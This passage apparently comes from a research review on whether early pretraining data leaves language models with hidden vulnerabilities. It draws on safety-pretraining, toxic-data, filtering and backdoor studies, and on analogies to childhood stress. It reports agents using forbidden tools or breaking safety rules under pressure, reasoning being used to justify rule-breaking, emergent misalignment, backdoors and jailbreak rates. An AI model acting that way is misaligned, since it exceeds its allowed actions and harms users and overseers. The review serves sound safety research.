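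Comparing a model that saw the synthetic text throughout training with one that saw it only in midtraining is more informative about recency. Both models had the same synthetic text in midtraining, and one had another 5 billion tokens of it earlier. Recency cannot explain a difference between them, because both trained on such text equally late. With positive text, the earlier exposure lowered the final rate from 24.2 to 13.2 percent, which could be due to timing or just to having more positive text. With negative text, the earlier exposure also lowered the final rate, from 44.6 to 26.9 percent, even though more bad examples should raise it.

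All these comparisons use one training run per condition, and each run cost about $35,000. This is a concern because Chang and colleagues found that the set of jailbreaks that succeeded depended more on random variation between pretraining runs than on the corpus.

### Testing the models under later stress

Tice and colleagues also looked for vulnerabilities that their questions might have missed. First, they continued training on 728 million tokens of harmless material (Python programming and multiple-choice questions). Whatever their pretraining data, the models stayed at about the level of misalignment they had reached after post-training. They did not return to their pretrained behaviour, although Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity would predict that they would. This was a mild test, though, because the models had already trained on the multiple-choice questions.

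In the second test, the team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of which had caused emergent misalignment in earlier work. All four models became broadly misaligned on all three datasets, and none was consistently better or worse than the others. The negative-text model therefore showed no sign of a latent vulnerability from a corpus full of harmful AI characters, which should have made it deteriorate more, and the positive-text model showed no sign of lasting protection, which should have made it deteriorate less. However, the test did not include the models with negative text only at the end, which were the most misaligned to begin with.

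It is less certain whether such effects survive a modern training pipeline. The team did not use reinforcement learning or train the models to reason at length. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) surveys later work with mixed results. The effects of midtraining persisted through reinforcement learning in one study, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. The paper also describes weaker effects when a model has to resist active pressure.

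### Starting safety training early in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or not at all. Before any safety material was introduced, the models trained only on text that a filter had judged safe.

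To create the safety material, a language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain the danger. It turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, the team also inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful text, so that the model being trained would learn to predict the tag when a text became dangerous.

Ordinary sampling draws each token from the model's ten most probable options. The tag allows an alternative, SafeBeam, which develops ten possible answers in parallel and repeatedly discards the half with the highest predicted probability of leading to the tag. Sam and colleagues tested both methods on the base models, then after instruction tuning, and again after a further round of fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics. The table shows which starting point gave the safest results.

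| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60 percent | The beginning |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60 percent | The beginning |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20 percent | The beginning |
| Prompts with optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20 or 60 percent |

The differences were clearest after mathematics fine-tuning. This fits the idea that early data can affect how well safety training survives later changes. Lu and colleagues found such an effect for data in the final window of pretraining. Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier interventions are generally better, but starting at the very beginning did not work best for ordinary sampling.

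An earlier start also meant more safety material. Models that started on the modified data 0, 20 and 60 percent of the way through training received 600 billion, 480 billion and 240 billion tokens of it, respectively. The team acknowledges this problem. The difference in amount could easily explain the SafeBeam results, because SafeBeam depends on how well the model has learned to predict the tag, and a model that starts earlier has had more training on that task.

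The amount of safety material does not explain the results for ordinary sampling as simply, since models with less of it sometimes did better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general facts and language from safe text first. That would favour a particular order of training, but not the earliest possible exposure to safety material. Recent exposure does not explain the differences between starting points either, because all the models given safety material kept training on it until the end. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether the effects of early safety training would last if that training stopped.

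The team trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using activations from the models' last layer. The classifier worked best on the models that had started earliest, especially those with warning tags. But these models did not give the safest answers under ordinary sampling, so a model can become better at distinguishing harmful text without becoming less likely to produce it.

### When bad data helps

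Early exposure to bad material might also protect a model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

With 10 percent of the data from 4chan, the base model was more toxic than one with clean data only. Its score on a test of abusive language was 49.5, compared with 41.4, on a scale from 0 to 100. After preference optimisation (DPO), the order reversed:

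| Share of 4chan data | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5 percent | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10 percent | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15 percent | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20 percent | 38.2 | 29.3 |

DPO therefore worked much better on models that had trained on some toxic text, while supervised fine-tuning made little difference. The clean model was less toxic than those models before DPO and more toxic afterwards, so the interaction does not depend on the scale used to measure toxicity. This is the opposite of a latent vulnerability, because the early toxic data caused an obvious problem and a benefit that appeared only after DPO.

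Li and colleagues think the toxic text gives the network a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They measure how far the direction v for one feature overlaps with the directions for others:

Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

All the vectors have length 1, so Eᵢ is close to 1 if feature i points in almost the same direction as another feature. If toxicity overlaps with another feature in this way, pushing the network away from toxicity also disrupts that other feature. In a tiny model with more features than dimensions, a rare feature's overlap with others fell as it became more common in the training data. In the larger models, classifiers could also recognise toxicity from the activations slightly more accurately after the models had trained on 4chan data.

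In a more direct test, the team steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, which are small parts of the network's attention mechanism, away from toxicity during text generation. With weak steering, toxicity was 36.3 in the clean model and 16.3 in the model with 10 percent 4chan data, and both models lost almost the same amount of language ability. Strong steering reduced toxicity to 2.6 in the 4chan model, but left that model worse at predicting ordinary text than the clean model under the same steering.

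Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that some bad data can make later correction easier, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model resilient under attack. Without steering, optimised attack strings succeeded on 80 percent of harmful requests with the clean model and 82 percent with the 4chan model. With strong steering, they succeeded on 46 and 38.5 percent, but the test had only 200 requests, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The experiment also varied only how much toxic text the corpus contained, so it does not show that the text has to come early.

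Sam and colleagues found that, under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of all. Raw harmful text may have helped the other models, but they also trained on refusals and explanations of why certain acts are harmful. A model that never saw those refusals and explanations could do worse even if raw harmful text doesn't help. The positive documents used by Tice and colleagues likewise often described an AI considering a harmful option before rejecting it.

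The most surprising result came from the negative-text model, whose documents described AIs making the harmful choice. When those documents appeared throughout training, the model ended up less misaligned than the natural model, including on the textbook questions (19 against 29 percent). Tice and colleagues suggest, following Li and colleagues, that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

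If negative text does protect a model, its timing or amount must matter, since adding it in midtraining or at the end left models more misaligned than the natural one. But part of the improvement came before post-training. Misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the share of negative documents stayed the same. The team has no explanation for this. It is too early to treat negative text as a protection, because the result comes from one run and no other experiment has shown the same reversal.

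Psychologists have found some evidence that mild adversity can build resilience. In 2010, Mark Seery and colleagues reported that, in a large sample of American adults, people who had been through some adversity had better mental health and coped better with recent misfortune than people who had been through either a great deal or none. The study relied on people's own reports and counted adversity over a whole lifetime, so it cannot show that mild hardship in childhood caused the difference.

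A 2004 study by Karen Parker and colleagues tested cause more directly by randomly assigning young squirrel monkeys either to stay with their group or to spend an hour apart from it once a week for ten weeks. In an unfamiliar cage several weeks later, the monkeys that had been separated clung to their mothers less, explored more and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. The study included only 20 monkeys. It also had no group that was first separated in adulthood, so it does not show that the benefit depended on age.

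Li and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a moderate amount of toxic data gave the best outcome after DPO and steering, though probably for a different reason. Brief separations may give a monkey practice at recovering from stress, whereas toxic text seems to give a model a clearer representation of the toxicity that post-training then suppresses.

### Why filtering works for knowledge

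Removing bad data could do harm if some of it helps. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for removing it anyway in *Deep Ignorance*, at least when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of pretraining documents and 9 percent of midtraining ones, and models trained on the filtered data showed no clear loss of other abilities.

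The study compared filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal states when the subject comes up. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary tests of the unwanted knowledge. After fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model quickly recovered the knowledge, while the filtered models did not. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

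This closely resembles the made-up case of first-aid posts. The circuit-broken model had trained on the dangerous text, ordinary tests did not reveal what it had kept, and harmless fine-tuning exposed it. The filtered model corresponds to the gardening copy. Early data can therefore leave a hidden weakness that later training exposes, although here a deliberate safeguard hid it. The comparison provides no evidence for or against the fourth claim, because the filter removed the text from both pretraining and midtraining.

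O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. Tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests do not require precise knowledge, so removing the most obvious examples may not prevent them. When the team tested models from an earlier project by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, filtering out generally harmful text had not consistently made them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks.

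The distinction between facts and tendencies is plausible and reconciles most of the results, but nobody has tested it by filtering both in the same model. It also has limits for both. Filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. Filtering text about AI lowered misalignment in Tice and colleagues' base models by 14 points, although only about 4 of those points remained after post-training.

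### Is the latest training always the strongest?

Recency is the simplest alternative to a sensitive period. The order experiment by Lu and colleagues fits it well, since the same safety text gave more protection when it came last. If recency were the only factor, each new stage of training would largely erase the effects of the one before.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* provides evidence against this. The 2026 study trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the gain in safety survived:

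persistence = [safety(S, then H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)]

S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. A value of 0 means the second stage completely undid the first, and 1 means it had no effect on safety. Most of the safety gain remained in every model tested. Because both stages came in post-training, the result shows that earlier training can last, but not that training early in a model's development has a special effect.

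The clearest advantage for early data comes from *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), in which models trained on abstract data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining. The abstract data improved question answering most when they came first, less when they came in the middle, and not at all on average when they came last, even at the best learning rate tested. Neither recency nor a low learning rate can easily explain this result. Adding three more rounds of the same data later had mixed effects, which suggests that the amount of data doesn't explain it either. Perhaps the first stage gives the network something that language learning can build on.

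That is an advantage for a skill, and it is unclear whether dispositions work the same way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which internal directions linked to personality traits emerge early in training and persist. But the behaviour a direction supports can change even if the direction remains, as with the 4chan models, which were easier to correct because they represented toxicity more clearly. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) interprets earlier work on safety pretraining as implying that how long data's effect lasts depends on when the data enters training. The evidence does not establish this for dispositions, because the studies that introduce safety text earlier also use more of it.

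Further training on neutral text could help distinguish a sensitive period from recency. Suppose two models train on the same amount of harmful text at the same learning rate, one early and one late, and then both continue on identical neutral text. If recency is the explanation, any extra effect of late exposure should shrink as both effects fade. If the late exposure fell in a sensitive period, much of the gap should remain. If the early exposure fell in one, the early model should end up more affected, despite having had longer to forget. None of the experiments on safety-relevant text has included this comparison.

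## How far the psychological model fits

The case for borrowing from psychology is an argument from analogy, which is easier to judge in separate steps:

1. Early experience shapes lasting structure in both people and language models.
2. In both, that structure can be silent, with no sign of it in ordinary behaviour.
3. In both, general adversity can reveal it, even adversity that has nothing in common with the early experience.
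4. Developers should therefore test models for weaknesses that early data left and general pressure brings out.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because two systems can share three features and differ in a fourth. If a premise were false, the analogy could still suggest useful experiments, but it would give no reason to expect a particular result.

### The case for an upbringing

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose raising a model more like a child, by teaching it a chosen set of values from the first token instead of only after pretraining. They would rewrite the training corpus as the experiences of a single narrator, who reads books and talks with teachers and relatives. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption, and then to ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.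 They expect values learned together with skills to be harder to remove than values added later. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has likewise suggested that alignment researchers learn from the people who raise children.

Aydin and colleagues did not test their proposal with an experiment. They warn against relying too heavily on intuitions about children, but add that humans are our only example of aligning a generally intelligent organism.

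*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested part of the idea. Its senior researchers include three of the proposal's authors. The team pretrained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. It inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents, judging each document's content by a written set of values. One model trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both stages, while others were trained without them. All the models then went through the same post-training.

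On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained with comments only in midtraining. With smaller models and less data, the gap was about 4 points. Comments in midtraining alone were at least as effective against jailbreaks as comments throughout.

This is better evidence about timing than most earlier studies of safety text, because both models trained on the same number of comments. But it compares late exposure with exposure spread across the whole run, not with early exposure alone. The learning rate was also falling during midtraining, so the late comments probably changed the weights less. The midtraining model also learned from the documents and the comments at different times, which may explain part of the gap between the two models. In a smaller experiment, the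 team kept the comments throughout but stopped training on the text of the harmful documents, and most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared.

In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests why early experience might matter more. When a distant cousin of his was a small child, he bit into a cherry tomato that burst in his mouth, and he still hates tomatoes in his thirties. Alexander calls this a trapped prior, a belief so strong that it colours every later experience and never gets corrected. In AI training, the learning rate usually starts high and then falls. If children also make larger updates than adults, a single bad event is more likely to leave them with a trapped prior, and their updates as adults are too small to correct it.

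Alexander uses AI training to explain children, not the reverse, and admits that the theory leaves a puzzle. Alexander nearly drowned as a child but still likes beaches, so how frightening an experience is doesn't seem to determine whether its effects last.

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured fully trained models' errors on each batch of their training data, in the original order. The models did about as badly on early batches as on text they had never seen. A simple version of this theory predicts nearly the opposite, that a model will retain its earliest data best.

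The mathematics of the training method explains part of this. The usual method, AdamW, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the final weights are a weighted average of all the updates. The update from step i counts with weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of the shrinking and T is the last step. A high learning rate at step i makes that update larger, but high rates afterwards shrink it again. With a constant rate, an update's weight falls exponentially with its age. The models retained early batches even less well than this formula implies, probably because later training had moved them to a place where the old updates no longer helped.

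The first premise could still hold despite this objection, because early text could affect later learning even after the model has forgotten it, as random labels did in the narrow image networks that Harwani and Zheng trained. But large early updates don't by themselves make early data more important.

### Silence and general adversity

The second premise, that the vulnerability stays hidden until later stress, has fair support. The male mice that Peña and colleagues stressed twice behaved normally until the second stress, and planted backdoors show that a behavior in a language model can also stay hidden until a trigger appears.

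The best objection is that bad data usually has obvious effects unless something hides them. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on the kinds of choices that depressed people make. The models' answers changed even on neutral and ambiguous prompts, and they favoured the depressive options on a standard depression questionnaire, so any reasonable test would have caught the change.

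However, routine post-training could hide such effects, because it suppresses bad behaviour in the situations it covers. The good examples in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments hid misalignment in this way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a harmless effect that can also stay hidden. The comments spread through pretraining improved choices on the moral dilemmas only if the post-training answers contained similar first-person comments.

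The third premise is much weaker. Some studies do put models under pressure similar to workplace stress. In *PropensityBench* (2025), urgent deadlines, performance demands and scarce resources pushed models towards using forbidden tools, and some did so much sooner than others. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) found that agents sacrificed safety when they could not both follow the rules and finish the task. Better reasoning made this worse, because the models used it to justify breaking the rules. But neither study varied the models' early training data, so the differences in resilience could come from size or post-training.

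Pressure also does not affect all models in the same way. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares how often agents broke safety rules when nobody asked them to, when the user asked, and when another character in the simulation pressed them to. The rates were 11.4, 11.3 and 9.4 percent for GPT-5.4, and 29.5, 43.1 and 48.1 percent for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

People and models can also react in opposite ways. *GAIN* (2026) studied decisions about whether to follow a norm. The prospect of personal gain raised the share of people who broke the norm from 10.9 to 20.1 percent, but it made the models less likely to do so. The leading models broke it 0.6 to 4.0 percent of the time. A list of human stressors is therefore a poor guide to what will strain a model.

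Further training on unrelated material is the best candidate for a model's equivalent of general adversity. Training on arithmetic weakened refusals by different amounts in the two branches that Lu and colleagues compared. This supports a limited version of the analogy's premise, but the branches differed in whether their training data included safety text, not in whether it included bad data.

### What the child brings

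Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, argues that an upbringing succeeds only because of what the child brings to it. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results, and that a rock would learn nothing there.

Byrnes draws on an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who compares a kind upbringing to a control lever on an alien spaceship. The lever works because of the machinery behind it, so someone who pries it off and takes it home cannot expect it to do anything. In children, evolution built the machinery that makes them respond to kindness with kindness. Conditional kindness is harder to build than unconditional kindness, just as an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather also needs a way to detect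 the cold.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues instead that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and architecture, partly because competent systems tend to converge on the same concepts and perhaps on similar values. Byrnes objected in the comments with the example of a chess program that wanders around a family home until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. It has a child's surroundings but learns only chess. Viteri replied that a language model is closer to what people mean by AI.

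Byrnes then argued that even a language model would differ from a child. A model that learned to predict a family's conversation would learn when other people say they are hungry, but it would not learn to report its own hunger. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a grammatical sign language without exposure to one, which a model that only predicts text could not do. Viteri suspects that models could invent a language if they first trained on other hard problems and then had to communicate, but the exchange included no test of this.

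A model can learn human behaviour by imitating text, without having human instincts, which partly answers Byrnes's objection. Byrnes accepts that enough imitation of children might produce childlike behaviour, but considers this a different proposal from giving an AI a childhood.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that models learn by imitation. A child in a violent home may become quick to notice threats without being taught to, whereas a model trained on violent text learns to predict violent text. The model may also form a clearer representation of violence, which could make later correction easier, as it seemed to with toxic forum posts. Bad data and childhood adversity are both harmful in a loose sense, but researchers cannot predict the effects of bad data from those of childhood adversity.

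If an AI keeps learning after release, Byrnes expects its early environment to matter less over time and its behaviour to depend mostly on its built-in drives and the real world. Byrnes still thinks an AI's childhood matters somewhat, because the AI might take irreversible actions or modify itself before those early effects wear off.

Similar patterns of development are also weak evidence for the analogy. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's learning curve can resemble a child's even if the underlying mechanisms differ. Stronger evidence would come from changing the training data, its order or the architecture, and checking whether development changes as the theory predicts.

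In *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), models learned best from music first, then poetry, then prose. The paper likens this to infants, who respond to rhythm before they learn words. The experiment shows that order matters for these models, but not that infants benefit from their own order for the same reason, since starting with regular patterns might help many kinds of learner.

The same caution applies to mental illness. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, report networks of symptom-like states that are denser in larger models. They consider whether the models are merely matching patterns or playing a persona, and conclude that these explanations either complement their own or fit the data less well. Even if they are right, we cannot tell from this finding whether early data made some models more vulnerable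 than others.

### Clocks, chronic stress and copies

A model has no biological clock. Its nearest equivalent is the learning rate, which engineers set. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens and placed 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. When they cut the learning rate sharply 70 percent of the way through, the text helped most if it came before the cut rather than at the end of training. Changing the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also changed which part of training the models retained best. So "early" has no fixed meaning across training runs, and a sensitive period found under one schedule may move or disappear under another.

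Models also have no known counterpart of chronic stress. In people, weeks of strain can change hormones, sleep and the brain, which can make each difficulty harder to bear than the last. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a thousand hostile conversations don't change how it starts the next one unless the developer has given it a memory or trained it on the transcripts. Pressure can build up within a single long task, and changes can accumulate over several rounds of training, but these are separate processes that need separate tests.

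The stressors in AI experiments often resemble the earlier training data, as the coding prompts did for models trained on insecure code. Such stressors are closer to triggers, so a failure under them does not show that the model has become fragile in general.

Research on models is easier in one respect, because developers can put identical copies under different stresses, whereas even experimenters who work with mice have to compare different animals.

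### The full experiment

Researchers have run an experiment in mice close to the one that would test the analogy. In *Environmental Programming of Susceptibility and Resilience to Stress in Adulthood*, Peña, Nestler and Bagot (2019) tested nine changes to the early lives of male mice, ranging from separation from the mother to a cage full of toys. An aggressive mouse then attacked some adults from each group, but not others, over ten days, so the team could also check how each early experience affected behaviour without later stress.

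As in Peña and colleagues' 2017 study, stress between days 10 and 20 of life made the mice more sensitive to the adult attacks, but earlier stress did not. The team had expected four weeks of mild, predictable restraint to build resilience, but it also increased sensitivity. The effects were not simply additive, and the team concluded that the results favoured a sensitive period.

However, the evidence is modest. For the mice stressed between days 10 and 20, none of the three average behaviour scores met both of the study's criteria for greater sensitivity. The count of socially avoidant mice met both criteria, but its published chi-square statistic of 54 looks too large for groups of about ten animals.

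A version for language models would use the three histories from the made-up first-aid case, in which the bad text appears early in pretraining, late in pretraining or not at all. The early and late models would train on the same amount of the bad text at the same learning rate. All the models would then go through the same neutral text and post-training, and the team would confirm that they behave equally well on ordinary tests.

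The team would then test copies of every model under three conditions: no stress, a cue that resembles the bad text, and an unrelated load. The load could be fine-tuning on arithmetic or a long task with a tight deadline, as long as it shares no subject, format or wording with the bad text. With five pretraining runs per history, the experiment would need 15 runs, which would cost about $525,000 at the price Tice and colleagues paid per run. The stress tests would cost much less because they use copies of models that are already trained.

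Existing studies fill only parts of this design:

| Study | Histories compared | Later conditions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Planted command in pretraining, or none | Matching cue | No late exposure, no unrelated load |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Bad data in fine-tuning, or none | Matching cue | No early exposure, no unrelated load |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous text throughout, or filtered out | Harmless training, retraining on the missing subject | No comparison of early and late |
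| Tice and colleagues | Stories of harmful AI throughout, late or not added | Harmless training, training on bad advice | Unequal behaviour beforehand; late-exposure models missing from the bad-advice test |
| Lu and colleagues | Safety text first, last or absent in the final window | Unrelated training | No bad data |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Good comments throughout, late, both or never | Unrelated training, changed chat format | No bad data, no early-only exposure |

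*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest to the psychological model on timing. After further training on chemistry lessons, all the models did worse on questions about values, but those with comments throughout pretraining kept the lead they already had, so this was not a hidden effect. The result for harmful requests is closer to the proposed test, because the models complied with only about 2 percent of one set of plain harmful requests before the chemistry training. Afterwards they complied with 20 to 60 percent, and comments throughout pretraining gave no clear protection. Adding back safety data equal to 5 percent of the chemistry examples restored the original rate in every model.

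No study has compared early and late bad data under an unrelated load after confirming equal behaviour. That comparison would be the most useful because the competing accounts predict different results:

| Account | With a matching cue | Under an unrelated load |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vulnerability with an early sensitive period | Early exposure does the most harm | Early exposure does the most harm |
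| Latent vulnerability with stronger recent effects | Late exposure does the most harm | Late exposure does the most harm, but early exposure still does some |
| A learned rule about contexts | Both exposed groups fail more than the clean one | No difference between histories |
| Bad data make correction easier | Exposed models may do no worse than clean ones | Exposed models do better than clean ones |
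| Ordinary forgetting | No difference between histories | All models get worse by the same amount |

An interaction would be easier to interpret here than in most psychological studies. If two models fail at exactly the same rate without stress but at different rates under stress, there is an interaction whether researchers compare percentages or log-odds.

It is hard to establish that the starting failure rates are the same. Suppose a clean model fails once in 10,000 prompts and an exposed model once in 1,000. A test with 500 prompts would probably find no failures in either. If a load then multiplies the odds of failure by 100 in both models, their failure rates rise to about 1 and 9 percent. The load had the same effect on both models on the log-odds scale, and the difference between them was there from the start, even though the result looks like a large interaction.

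The failure rate is the better main scale for a developer because it measures what users experience. But the team should choose it in advance and also report log-odds, since the two scales can lead to different remedies. If the difference existed all along, a larger version of the ordinary test could find it before release. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. For rarer failures, measuring the probability that the model assigns to a bad answer may take less testing than waiting for one to appear.
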